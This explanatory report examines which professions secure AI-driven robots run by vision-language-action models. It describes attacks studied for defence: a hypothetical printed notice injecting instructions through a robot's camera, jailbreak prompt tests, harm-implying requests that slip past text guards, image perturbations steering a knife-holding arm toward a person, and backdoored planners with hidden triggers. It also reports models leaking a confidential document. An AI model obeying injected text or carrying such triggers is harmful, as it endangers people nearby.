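# Who is responsible for the security of AI-driven robots: AI safety, cybersecurity and robotics engineering

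## What is being secured, and which three professions have a claim to it?

A robot foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that turns sensor readings and an instruction into a robot's movements. The most common kind is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and words as input and outputs motor commands. An AI-driven robot is a machine that uses such a model to choose some or all of its physical actions. Companies also call this "physical AI", and researchers call it "embodied AI".

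Anyone who can steer a robot's AI model can also steer the robot, so someone has to protect the model from deliberate attack. Three professions have some claim to that job. AI safety researchers study how AI models come to behave harmfully, and how to align them (make them pursue what people intend), test them and oversee them. Cybersecurity specialists protect computers, networks and data from attack. Robotics engineers design robots and keep them from injuring people.

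Such robots already work outside laboratories. In May 2026 the warehouse-robot company Nomagic (2026) announced that it was bringing VLA systems into the live operations of Brack.Alltron, a Swiss online retailer that runs autonomous shifts through nights and Sundays. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that its model halved the number of times a person had to step in because of a robot's own error. Google DeepMind tried its Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, where humanoid robots sorted loose parts into trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports a 96% success rate, also the developer's own figure. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids from the robot maker Apptronik into its warehouses over four years if trials go well,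 according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

OpenVLA, an older model, is the easiest to follow step by step because its developers published the weights, code and training data. The paper *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the whole process.

Suppose an operator types "put the red box in the tray". The robot's camera supplies an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which the model handles as a grid of small patches. Two vision encoders turn each patch into a list of numbers; one is better at identifying objects and the other at locating them. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A small network called a projector converts the lists into the format used for these tokens. The patches then enter the language model as tokens, together with those of the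 instruction.

The language model then predicts the next tokens, as it does with any text. Here those tokens encode a movement as seven values: three for the shift of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the opening of the gripper.

Movement is continuous and tokens are not, so the developers cut the range of each value into 256 bins. The bottom of the range is the 1st percentile of that value in the training data and the top is the 99th, which makes each bin

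width = (99th percentile − 1st percentile) / 256.

If, hypothetically, those percentiles were −2 and +2 centimetres per step, each bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres. Percentiles work better than the minimum and maximum because a few extreme movements in the data would otherwise make every bin wider. The language model's vocabulary had no room for 256 new entries, so the developers overwrote the 256 tokens it used least. Each of these tokens now represents a movement of a certain size instead of a rare piece of text. The developers then trained the model on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations until it reliably predicted the recorded actions. On a single graphics card, the model produces about six actions a second, using the camera's view of each result to predict the next action.

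*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced the recipe and the name "vision-language-action model". When RT-2 received a robot task, the software allowed it to output only valid action tokens. This bears on security because RT-2 in this mode could not decline a request in words, as a chatbot can. It could only move or signal that the task was over.

Many newer models pass the language model's internal state to a separate module, the action expert, instead of emitting action tokens, a distinction *SA-VLA* (2026) draws. In the most common version, which *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) traces to a model called π0, the action expert starts with random noise and reshapes it over several passes into a short stretch of future movement that fits the camera's view. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025),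 a survey of the field, finds that developers are moving towards continuous methods like this because they give smoother motion.

Another model may direct the VLA model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, by Hansen and Xu, describes a Google model that talks with people, plans multi-step tasks and hands the motor work to a VLA model. It can also call tools such as Google Search. These models don't all have to run inside the robot. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers and so responds with some delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, while Google DeepMind (2026) also offers a smaller VLA model that runs on the robot itself. The system to be secured may therefore include a robot, a network connection and a data centre that belongs to someone else.

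Whichever approach a developer takes, the model's output goes to a low-level controller, which is conventional software that typically runs hundreds of times a second. The controller calculates how far and how hard each joint must turn to produce the specified movement, then drives the motors. Engineers can set limits on speed and force in the controller, and those limits hold whatever the model outputs.

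An older robot divides the work among separate programs. A perception program finds the objects it was built to find and passes on a list of labels and positions. A planning program uses the list to compute a path, and a control program follows the path. Each program can have its own team or supplier, who can test it against a written specification, and an engineer who wants to know why the arm went left can read the list and the path. Xu and colleagues note that this pipeline is brittle and copes badly with whatever its builders did not foresee. Early attempts to add language models kept the division. The language model chose from a menu of skills such as "pick" and "place", and separate controllers carried them out. An end-to-end VLA model removes the division. It can go from image to movement without a list of objects or a written plan, so there may be no natural point where one team's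 responsibility stops and another's begins.

Not every AI-driven robot goes that far. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes foundation models that handle a robot's perception, its planning, or the whole path from image to action.

### Safety, security and the misused robot

In everyday English "safe" and "secure" are near synonyms, but engineers distinguish them by whether someone intended the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its ability to withstand "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations".

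They use the example of a message sent over a noisy line to explain why the two need different tools. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which the receiver computes again to see whether noise has changed anything. This works well against noise but not against a person who alters the message, because she can compute a new checksum to match. To stop her, the sender needs a secret key. Similarly, a safeguard that helps a robot cope with a dirty lens may fail against someone who has searched for a pattern that defeats it.

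Many people do not follow the usage that Lin and colleagues propose. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 International AI Safety Report counts malicious use of AI as a safety matter. People in both cybersecurity and AI safety therefore regard "AI security", the protection of AI models against deliberate attack, as part of their own field.

Misuse of a robot can be both a security problem and a safety problem, and Lin and colleagues place it where the two fields overlap. For example, an employee with a valid login might tell a robot to drop a heavy crate while a colleague is standing underneath. This is a security problem because the employee is an adversary with a harmful purpose. Yet the employee has stolen no password and altered no data, and the robot has obeyed an authorised user. The obvious remedy is a model that recognises the request as harmful and refuses it. Building one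 is alignment work, which Lin and colleagues list under safety.

Developers have to decide how to classify such cases. Google DeepMind has released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of 1,500 prompts that test whether a person can talk a robot into a dangerous action. UA.News reports a "safety rate" of 98.8% for a system that includes Google's large model Gemini 4 Argon, and 73.5% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. These are the developer's scores on its own test. Despite the term "safety rate", ASIMOV-Jailbreak would be a security test under Lin and colleagues' definitions, because its prompts imitate attackers.

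Sorting by intent is also difficult in practice. A malicious employee and a confused one may give the robot the same instruction. An investigator can ask afterwards what the person wanted, but a company has to decide which department builds the safeguard before it can know the person's intent.

### Whether the movement was within limits, and whether it was right

Another distinction cuts across the one between safety and security. Kim and colleagues separate action safety from decision safety. Action safety concerns the movement itself: the arm avoids collisions, no joint goes past its stop, and the force on anything it touches stays within bounds. Decision safety concerns whether the movement was the right thing to do in the situation. Their example is a soft toy, which a robot must not put down on a hot stove. A robot can do that slowly, gently and without touching anything else, and pass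 every check on its motion. (They add a third category, human-centred safety, for whether people find a robot predictable and trustworthy over time.)

The distinction matters because the two kinds of safety need different mechanisms. A filter that limits force and distance cannot distinguish settings where handing someone a knife is dangerous from those where it is fine. A language model that can make that distinction is too slow and too unreliable to prevent a collision a fraction of a second away. Kim and colleagues write that robot safety was mainly action safety before foundation models arrived, and they count the established robot safety standards among the measures that work at that level. They treat attacks through language or through what the camera captures chiefly as threats to decision safety.

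### The three professions side by side

Most of the AI safety and cybersecurity methods listed below come from Lin and colleagues. In the robotics column, functional safety means engineering that uses tested stops, limits and monitors to keep a machine safe when a part fails. NIST is the US government's standards institute.

| | AI safety | Cybersecurity | Robotics engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
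| Harm it fears | A model that pursues the wrong goal or misjudges an unfamiliar situation | An intruder who steals, alters or disables data and systems | A machine that strikes, crushes or traps a person |
| Usual methods | Training on human feedback, written principles for the model, red teaming, interpretability | Threat modelling, access control, encryption, input checks, patching | Risk assessment, functional safety, speed and force limits, emergency stops |
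| Standards and venues | Machine-learning conferences, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Security conferences such as USENIX Security, NIST's catalogue of security controls, IEC 62443 for industrial systems | Robotics conferences, ISO 10218 for industrial robots, IEC 61508 for functional safety |
| What counts as success | The model does what people intended and stays under their control | Data and systems stay confidential, intact and available under attack | The machine stays within its limits and reaches a safe state when a part fails |

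The three professions overlap more than the table's columns suggest. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke a failure, is common in cybersecurity as well, and many researchers publish in more than one of these venues. But the bottom row describes three different results, and a robot can achieve any one of them without achieving the others.

### A printed notice in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse robot with a VLA model moves cartons from a conveyor to the shelves. A carton arrives with a printed notice taped to its side, instructing all robots to stack cartons in front of the emergency exit. The person who taped it there works for neither the warehouse nor any of its suppliers, has no password, and has never accessed the company's network, but the robot's camera captures the notice along with the carton.

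An older robot would normally ignore the notice. Its perception program looks for barcodes and the edges of boxes, and doesn't pass lettering that matches neither to the planner. In a model built like OpenVLA, the image patches that show the lettering enter the language model along with the operator's instruction. The instruction arrives as text and the notice as part of a picture, so a developer can train the model to obey only the text, but nothing in the design enforces that restriction.

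The warehouse is an invented case, and a given model might well ignore the notice. Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 could put objects down next to particular numbers or icons even though its robot training data contained no such cues, because what it had learned about symbols from the web carried over to controlling the arm. In those trials, however, the user's command referred to the symbol. The result shows that printed marks can guide a robot's movements when a user asks for it, but not that a robot will follow a notice without being asked. Kim and colleagues do list manipulation through prompts and through perception among the ways to get past a robot's safeguards.

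Suppose it doesn't. The robot carries each carton to the exit at the permitted speed, keeps its distance from everyone and sets the carton down gently, so action safety is intact. Decision safety failed with the first carton, and nobody may notice until there is a fire. Cybersecurity could claim the case because an attacker caused it, or decline it because nobody broke into anything. AI safety could claim it because the model misjudged what counts as an instruction, or decline it because the harm was deliberate. Robotics engineering could claim it because a robot put people in danger, or decline it because every movement stayed within its limits.

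## Why can none of the three secure the model alone?

Suppose the warehouse with the taped notice has one safeguard from each profession. The cybersecurity team monitors the network, the AI developer filters the operator's instructions before they reach the model, and the robotics engineers have limited the arm's speed and force. All three work as designed, but the robot still stacks cartons in front of the emergency exit.

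### What each safeguard observes

A network monitor records which computers exchange data, how much and by what protocol, and raises an alarm when the traffic is unusual or matches a known attack. If the model runs on a cloud server, the traffic consists of camera images going out and movement commands coming back, between the usual addresses and at the usual rate. One of those images shows the notice, but the connection is probably encrypted. Even if the monitor could decrypt it, the image would look like the other photographs of cartons that the robot sends all day. If the model runs on the robot, there may be no traffic to record.

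The instruction filter checks only typed text, in this case the operator's request to move cartons from the conveyor to the shelves. The attacker's words are inside a picture, so the filter never receives them.

The controller that enforces the speed and force limits measures how fast each joint turns and how hard it pushes, and engineers may add a sensor for the distance to the nearest person. These measurements don't show where a carton is going, because it weighs the same and moves at the same speed whether it is on its way to the shelves or to the exit.

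So all three safeguards accurately report normal operation. The harm depends on where the cartons end up and what the door is for, and none of the safeguards measures either.

Each profession could extend its own safeguard. The engineers could mark the floor in front of the exit as a zone the arm may not enter, which would stop this attack whatever the model did. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), an opinion piece by an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argues for safeguards of this kind, which "don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. But somebody has to think of each zone in advance. A notice that sent the cartons to the fire extinguisher would require another zone, and so would one that sent them to the electrical cabinet.

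The developer could also have the filter read the camera images. But warehouses contain many printed words, and a robot should obey some of them, such as "this way up". The filter would have to determine which words count as instructions and what would happen if the robot followed them, which is the same judgement the robot's own model got wrong.

### Three checks with the same blind spot

Using several safeguards can help because an attack must get past all of them, so no single one has to be perfect. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. The following figures are illustrative.

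Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, a miss by one check tells us nothing about whether the others will miss too, and the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If each of the three checks misses 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, 10 out of 10,000 attacks succeed. If they all miss the same attacks, the second and third checks stop no additional attacks, and 1,000 succeed. This is the worst case, because three checks together never miss more than the best of them would miss alone.

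Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Let *s* be the share of attacks in a blind spot common to all three checks, and suppose their errors are independent everywhere else. Each check still misses 10% overall, so outside the blind spot it misses (0.10 − *s*)/(1 − *s*) of attacks. The share that gets past all three is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × ((0.10 − *s*)/(1 − *s*))³.

With *s* at 1%, about 1.07% of attacks get through, more than ten times the figure under independence. With *s* at 5%, about 5.01% get through. In both cases, the blind spot accounts for nearly all of the attacks that get through.

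The calculation still underestimates the risk because it assumes that attacks are chosen at random. An attacker who discovers the blind spot will exploit only that, so the 10% average means very little against her.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found an overlap of this sort among text guards, which are AI models that classify text as harmful or harmless. They gave a VLA model called π0.5 five ordinary tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on the stove, and attached a reason to each. Some reasons were harmless. Others involved hurting someone, such as a cat that likes to sit on the stove, and either only implied the harm, stated facts from which it followed, or announced it. The task and kitchen stayed the same whatever the reason. They ran the robot 175 times at each level and showed the instructions to three guards. Two human annotators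 also judged a sample.

| Reason given for the task | Runs in which the robot completed it | Instructions each guard flagged | Instructions people judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 97.1% | 0% | 10% |
| Harm implied | 95.4% | 0–6% | 82% |
| Harm follows from stated facts | 96.6% | 0–33% | 96% |
| Harm announced | 95.4% | 92–98% | 100% |

The three guards missed 8%, 2% and 6% of blunt requests. If those errors were independent, about one blunt request in 10,000 would get past all three. On instructions where the harm was implied, two of the guards flagged nothing, so running all three together would have missed 94%, the same share as the best guard missed alone.

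These guards were built for chatbots, so Karne and Balaji also reset the thresholds using harmless robot instructions. When a guard wrongly flagged 1 to 3% of those instructions, 50 to 90% of the implied-harm runs still ended with the task done and no alarm. Reducing that share to 13 to 62% meant wrongly flagging about one harmless instruction in ten. A warehouse that runs overnight with few staff could hardly work with such a filter.

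A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of its 560 runs with a reason attached, and it failed just as completely when the reason was harmless. Apparently, it could not process the extra sentence because it had been trained only on short fixed commands. Without the harmless reasons for comparison, a tester might have concluded that it was much safer than the first model.

AI safety researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in the language models underlying both robot models. The separation weakened after robot training, most of all for implied harm, where it fell by 0.20 in one model family and 0.27 in the other on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). When used as an alarm on π0.5, the probe flagged only 12 to 16% of harmful instructions. A classifier that only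 counted words also did very well, so the probes may have partly relied on vocabulary. The study also covers only one kitchen, five tasks and two models. Still, the results give AI safety researchers a reason to retest their tools after robot training, even if the tools worked on the underlying language model.

### Whether it all comes down to the model or the machine

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey from Shandong University, that many failures arise from the way model and machine fit together, when neither has a flaw of its own. If so, the professions cannot prevent these failures by each fixing the flaws in its own area. The survey gives four reasons for this view.

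A plan can make sense in words and still be physically dangerous. For example, a model told to grasp a fragile glass quickly may understand the instruction, pick the right glass and move fast, but friction may not hold the glass at that acceleration, so it slips and breaks. The plan may not account for this because language contains very little about friction.

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, saw a cruder version of this on a real robot. They had language models steer a small wheeled robot around an office on tasks related to delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people driving the same robot completed 95%. Each model had only five runs per task, and newer models have since been released, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. During testing, one model sent the robot down a staircase. The model began to avoid stairs after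 the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. They add that nobody could list every such constraint for a more complicated machine.

This reason is valid, but robotics engineering already offers a partial solution. An engineer can cap acceleration or fit a sensor that stops the wheels at an edge, and neither measure depends on the model's understanding. Cases where the movement is physically normal are harder to handle.

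Such cases are failures of decision safety, and they fall under another of the four reasons: the same action can have very different consequences in different circumstances. Ma and colleagues write it in the notation of control theory,

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at time t and aₜ is the action. The next state depends on both, so nobody can call an action safe without knowing the state. Pushing an object to the edge of a table may be part of tidying up, or it may drop the object on someone's foot.

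In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated scenes that require the same movement, one harmless and one not. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into either an ordinary slot or a power socket. For the main experiment, they trained four VLA models only on harmless demonstrations and tested them on ten such pairs. As training went on, the models got better at both the harmless tasks and the harmful ones, which they had never practised. By the end, π0, the strongest of the four, completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the harmful ones.

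Those percentages are low because the models were clumsy, so they could make a model look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the robot reached the point just before the harm became irreversible. π0 reached that point in 61% of the harmful runs, so in many of the runs that count as failures, it had nearly completed the task and failed only at the end.

The result also held on a real robot arm, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous parts and a soft mannequin for the infant. Across five families of tasks, with 100 trials per condition, π0 completed 46.0% of the harmless versions and 39.6% of the harmful ones. For handing something to a baby, the rates were 89% and 82%. The requests were undisguised, and a limit on speed or force could not separate the harmful tasks from the harmless ones because the paired tasks need comparable movements.

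Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies from AI safety. Adding examples of refusal to the training data cut harmful completions on the real arm from 39.6% to 0.4%, while harmless completions stayed about the same at 47.4%. This is the best result for any single profession's method in the evidence discussed here. However, the refusal examples came from the same kind of paired scenes as the test, so it is still unknown how the method would handle a hazard that nobody had thought to include. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs whose safe and unsafe versions look alike.

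The other remedy was a separate AI model that checked the scene and the instruction and could halt the robot. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing valuables away. It also raised a false alarm in a third of the harmless scenes in the fire category. A company that relied on this model would probably not know that it missed hazards to property.

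Ma and colleagues' remaining two reasons concern what happens over time. Small errors can grow as they pass from perception to planning to movement. A robot that sees only part of an object may misjudge which object it is, choose the wrong goal and then pursue it competently. Sharrock and colleagues describe a model that reasonably tried to warn them about some stairs. Because it had moved the robot closer to take a photograph, a small steering error sent the robot over the edge.

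Steps that are each safe can also be unsafe in combination. The survey gives the example of a robot that tightens the bolts of an assembly in a plausible order but produces a weak joint, because tightening each bolt shifts the load on the others. In the warehouse, twenty cartons left near the exit would block it, though one would only be a nuisance. A check that examines one movement at a time has no obvious point at which to stop the robot.

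The four reasons explain why AI-driven robots are hard to make safe, even without an attacker. They bear on security only because an attacker can look for the circumstances in which an ordinary action does harm. Some are already familiar to robotics engineers, who have long designed controllers around state and accumulated error. Ma and colleagues also overstate the contrast with software when they write that digital systems give identical outputs for identical inputs. A bank's computer, for example, answers the same withdrawal request differently depending on the balance.

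They also go too far in calling checks before execution "fundamentally insufficient". A zone that no arm can enter protects whoever is inside it in every circumstance, as Barez's proposal assumes. But a more modest version of their claim holds. When harm depends on context, it can occur even if the model follows its instruction and the machine obeys its limits, so there may be no faulty part for any one profession to repair. HazardArena supports this version well, at least for the models it tested.

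### Measuring harm by a robotics standard

Robotics engineers might object that much of this evidence uses AI researchers' ideas of harm. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its definitions on the engineers' own ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. A violation is critical if a robot holding a dangerous tool comes too close to a person. It is dangerous if the arm or its load moves too fast, or if the gripper lets go too early. It is risky if the robot hits something it should not touch.

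Huang and colleagues made small changes to the camera images reaching two robot-control models, without changing the instructions. They ran 20 tests in each of nine simulated scenarios and reported that the attacks succeeded 56% of the time on average. Their results table gives an average of about 58%, and the rates they report for separate categories don't match the table either, so it is hard to be more precise than "more than half". Both models were small, with 10 to 100 million parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

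The study also compared how smoothly the robots moved under attack, because limits on speed or acceleration can easily catch sudden jerks. Attacks on one model, Baku, succeeded in about 66% of runs but made the robot move erratically. Attacks on the other, ACT, succeeded in about 50% of runs, and the robot's movements stayed close to normal. An attacker may therefore have to accept a lower success rate to stay within the robot's limits, which is a reason to have them.

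In a further test, the researchers replayed movements produced under attack on a real arm holding a knife. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. This shows that a real arm can carry out the movements, but not that they would get past the safeguards of a properly protected installation. ISO/TS 15066 describes sensors that stop the robot when someone enters its workspace. Huang and colleagues measured how often the model's actions broke the thresholds, but not whether such a stop would have cut in first. It probably would have if the sensor worked independently of the robot's cameras.

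Against ACT, the attack worked half the time when the attacker had full access to the model and only a tenth of the time otherwise. Cybersecurity would make this kind of attack harder by keeping the model's parameters secret and protecting images on their way from camera to server. Neither measure would help against the notice on the carton, because the camera's image of it is genuine.

Some harms cross no physical threshold. Sharrock and colleagues tested whether their language models would reveal confidential information under pressure. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop in an empty office, possibly without recognising that the document on it was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but gave the laptop's exact location. These are single exchanges and the paper gives no rates, so we can't tell how common such lapses are, but they show that a robot can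 cause a data breach while standing still. A cybersecurity team would recognise this as its own problem if it thought of the robot as something that can leak data.

An attacker can also do harm by making a robot stop. Ma and colleagues describe attacks that leave a robot unable to act although its perception still works. Functional safety usually treats a stop as the safe outcome, but an emergency stop is no defence against these attacks. If a robot stops halfway through helping a patient out of bed, the stop itself may injure the patient.

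### Tampering that ordinary tests do not reveal

The attacks described so far happen while the robot is working, but an attacker can also act before the robot arrives. Robot companies often take a general language model from a supplier and adapt it to their robots with a small set of extra parameters. In *MuTRAP*, a paper from Binghamton University, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tampered with only those extra parameters. The supplier's model was unchanged, so a company that checked it for tampering would have found none.

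Al Nahian and colleagues tested planners built on seven language models that had been tampered with to write a harmful plan when their input contained a hidden trigger. With the trigger present, the planners wrote the harmful plan in 97.3 to 100% of cases. Without it, they behaved correctly 99.4 to 100% of the time. In a household simulator, tampered planners completed ordinary chores about as often as clean ones; for Llama-2-7B, the averages were 70.7% and 68.8%. The researchers also demonstrated a harmful plan on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand, but gave no success rate.

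An acceptance test is therefore unlikely to find the problem, because the robot does everything the buyer asks of it. A network monitor would record an ordinary request to the usual server. Limits on speed and force would still let the arm cut slowly, because cutting is part of its job. Cybersecurity has a suitable tool, the digital signature, which shows who produced a file and whether anyone has changed it since. But someone has to think of a small parameter file as software that needs a signature, and a valid signature doesn't help if someone tampered with the supplier's own training data.

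This evidence comes only from models that wrote plans as text, not from VLA models, which control an arm directly. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. Al Nahian and colleagues left testing defences to later work.

The Binghamton group has since built a defence called PROTEA, which uses one language model to assess plans written by another. According to Head Topics' *Researchers Warn AI Hacked Robots Can Attack Users, Develop Defense*, it checks whether each step serves the robot's goal and tracks how the scene has changed. For example, a robot might put someone's vital medicine into a cardboard box and later receive an instruction to throw the box away. A check on that instruction alone would allow it, but PROTEA takes the earlier step into account and re-evaluates the plan. PROTEA therefore addresses the problem of safe steps that add up to harm, which the other safeguards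 here mostly do not address.

It is unclear how well PROTEA works. One of the researchers, Shiqi Zhang, calls it "reasonably accurate", but Head Topics gives no figures. PROTEA also needs a written plan, which an end-to-end VLA model does not have to produce. Because PROTEA's judge is a language model, it may have gaps, as the judge in HazardArena did with property.

### Who could prevent, detect and repair each attack

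The table below shows how the three professions might divide the work of defending against the main kinds of attack. The attacks come from Ma and colleagues' survey and the experiments above. The division of work is inferred from each profession's usual methods, and a company may arrange it differently.

Of the three professions, cybersecurity comes closest to handling an attack alone in the case of forged motor commands, a problem it already knows from cars and factories. Even then, preventing an injury may depend on an independent stop designed by robotics engineers. Coverage is weakest against misleading text or objects in front of the camera. AI safety can train the model to resist them, but if that training fails, the other two professions may have no way to detect the attack.

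| Kind of attack | AI safety | Cybersecurity | Robotics engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in innocent wording | Prevents: trains the model to refuse. Detects: screens instructions. Repairs: retrains on missed cases | Prevents: restricts who may instruct the robot | Prevents only harms that break a limit or enter a marked zone |
| Misleading text or object in the camera's view | Prevents: trains the model to resist it. Repairs: retrains the model | Usually detects nothing, as nobody has entered the network | Detects only a broken limit or an entry into a marked zone |
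| Altered camera images | Prevents in part: trains the model on altered images | Prevents: protects the camera and its connection. Detects: checks images for tampering. Repairs: replaces the compromised part | Detects: measures distance to people with separate sensors |
| Tampered model or training data | Detects: tests for hidden behaviour. Repairs: retrains from clean data | Prevents: checks suppliers and signatures | Prevents only harms that break a limit or enter a marked zone |
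| False signals to other sensors, such as lidar or gyroscopes | Prevents in part: trains the model to tolerate faulty readings | Prevents: authenticates signals where the technology allows | Detects: compares independent sensors. Repairs: shields or replaces the sensor |
| Forged motor commands or disrupted timing | No direct role | Prevents: authenticates commands. Detects: monitors the control network. Repairs: patches the flaw | Detects: triggers an independent stop |
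| Input that makes the robot freeze | Prevents: trains the model to resist it. Repairs: retrains the model | Detects only attacks that cross the network | Detects: times out when an expected movement does not follow |

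## How did the problem fall outside each profession's scope?

All three professions decided what they were responsible for before anyone used a single AI model to run a robot. Their decisions made sense for the machines of the time, but each relied on an assumption that does not hold for AI-driven robots, so none of them had planned for something like the notice on the carton.

### Robotics engineering: fences, stops and a written program

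Factories have used robots since the early 1960s. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) dates the first death caused by a robot to 1979 and describes how agencies and companies then began work that led to safety standards.

ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), the first edition of the international safety standard ISO 10218, has two basic principles. Nobody should be close to the robot while it runs automatically. When somebody has to go near it to teach it a movement or look for a fault, the hazards should be eliminated or at least reduced.

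The standard defines three spaces. The maximum space is everything the arm, its tool and its load can reach. Limiting devices reduce this to a restricted space, which the robot must not leave even if a part fails in a foreseeable way. A fence or light screen encloses a safeguarded space around the restricted one, and an interlock can stop the robot when someone opens the gate. A technician who has to work inside can run the arm slowly enough to leave time to step back, and can hold a device that must stay in a set position for the arm to move.

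ISO also required that no foreseeable failure of a single component disable these protections, unless the failure left the robot in a safe condition. For example, an engineer might fit two switches to the gate so that the robot still stops if one sticks. This works well against chance failures, because two independent switches rarely stick at the same time, but less well against a person, who can disable both.

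The standard's list of hazards does not include deliberate tampering. It covers faults in protective devices and control circuits, moving parts, stored energy, explosive atmospheres, noise, electromagnetic interference, and human error at every stage from design to maintenance. ISO described these as examples, so engineers could add sabotage. But ISO also defined risk as a combination of the probability and severity of injury. Engineers can estimate from experience how often a relay fails, but they have no comparable figure for how often someone will want to tamper with one.

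ISO warned that the arm movements of early industrial robots were "difficult to predict" and could vary with the product and the surroundings, although people often describe these robots as predictable. This unpredictability was one reason to keep people behind a fence. However, a competent person prepared the robot's program, and ISO's standard had a section on verifying it. The programmer could look up the arm's next movement even if a bystander might not guess it.

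The fence also made most programming mistakes harmless to people, because a wrong movement could only damage equipment and goods. Manufacturers later began to sell collaborative robots, which work next to people without a fence. At the same time, they were moving safety functions from fixed wiring into software, as *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes. Limits on speed and force, like those in ISO/TS 15066, partly replaced the fence by making collisions less harmful.

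ISO has since revised the standard several times. The 2025 revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Work on it therefore began around 2017, about six years before Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model".

Robotics engineering therefore assumed that someone had written and checked the robot's program, and that nobody wanted the robot to do harm. A VLA model has no such program, so its next movement depends on the camera image, and the person who put up the notice chose what that image would show.

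### Cybersecurity: from the office to the robot

Cybersecurity methods come mostly from office IT, where an attacker typically wants data and a technician can install an update overnight. They had to change for operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as factory lines. Mayoral-Vilches compares IT, OT and robotics. Office computers last three to five years and get frequent updates, while factory systems last 10 to 20 years and rarely get any, often because the manufacturer has to approve them first. A short delay can be critical in a factory or a robot but hardly matters in an office. Security tests are widespread in IT, rare in OT and mostly absent in robotics. These are one specialist's judgements, not measurements, and some are crude, such as his claim that IT tolerates failures of data integrity, which a bank would dispute.

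Factory designers had long relied on isolation. If no outsider could reach the network, the machines on it could trust one another, and many older systems still work this way, according to *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*. Then companies connected their factories to outside networks. Quarta and colleagues list some of the consequences. In 2014, after the Stuxnet worm, an attack on a German steel mill left its operators unable to shut down a blast furnace. In 2015, the US response team for industrial control systems received reports of 295 incidents, 22 of which had reached the core of critical control systems.

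As early as 2009, *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues) found "a marked void" in thinking about these risks. The paper noted that safety had long been a concern in robotics, but that people judged it assuming there was no adversary.

The researchers tested three robots: the Rovio, a webcam on wheels; the Spykee, a toy "spy" robot with a camera; and the RoboSapien V2, a toy humanoid with working hands. The Rovio had no password by default. Even after its owner set one, anyone who could reach the robot over the network could watch its video without the password. The Spykee encrypted its remote connections but never checked who was at the other end. The researchers put a computer between the robot and its owner, posed as each to the other, and obtained the login. They warned that an attacker could use the Rovio or the Spykee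 to spy on a child in her bedroom.

The robots could do very little. The RoboSapien managed to pick up a set of keys but could not open a door or light a match. Denning and colleagues add that conventional security practice could have prevented many of the attacks, so existing tools could have solved most of the security problems of household robots in 2009.

Quarta and colleagues did the same kind of study on industrial robots. They found flaws that let them remotely take over the controller of a widely used arm. They also searched public indexes of internet-connected devices and found 28 industrial robots that anyone could reach, including one with its login system switched off.

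To decide what counted as an attack, they listed what a robot should normally be able to do: read its sensors accurately, execute its control logic, move precisely and not harm people. An attacker might, for example, alter the controller so that the arm puts tiny defects into products. This definition works well for a robot with a written program, because any departure from the program is evidence of an attack or a fault. The second requirement is much less useful for a robot controlled by a VLA model, because the model is the control logic. The robot that stacks cartons in front of the exit has read its camera accurately and executed the model exactly as its developers built it.

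### A small specialism and what it protected

Research on robot security increased around 2016. Mayoral-Vilches identifies three groups that started at almost the same time, all working on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free software framework that many robotics engineers use to connect a robot's programs. Early versions of ROS did little to check who was sending a message. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, describes early studies in which researchers injected false data and commands into ROS programs.

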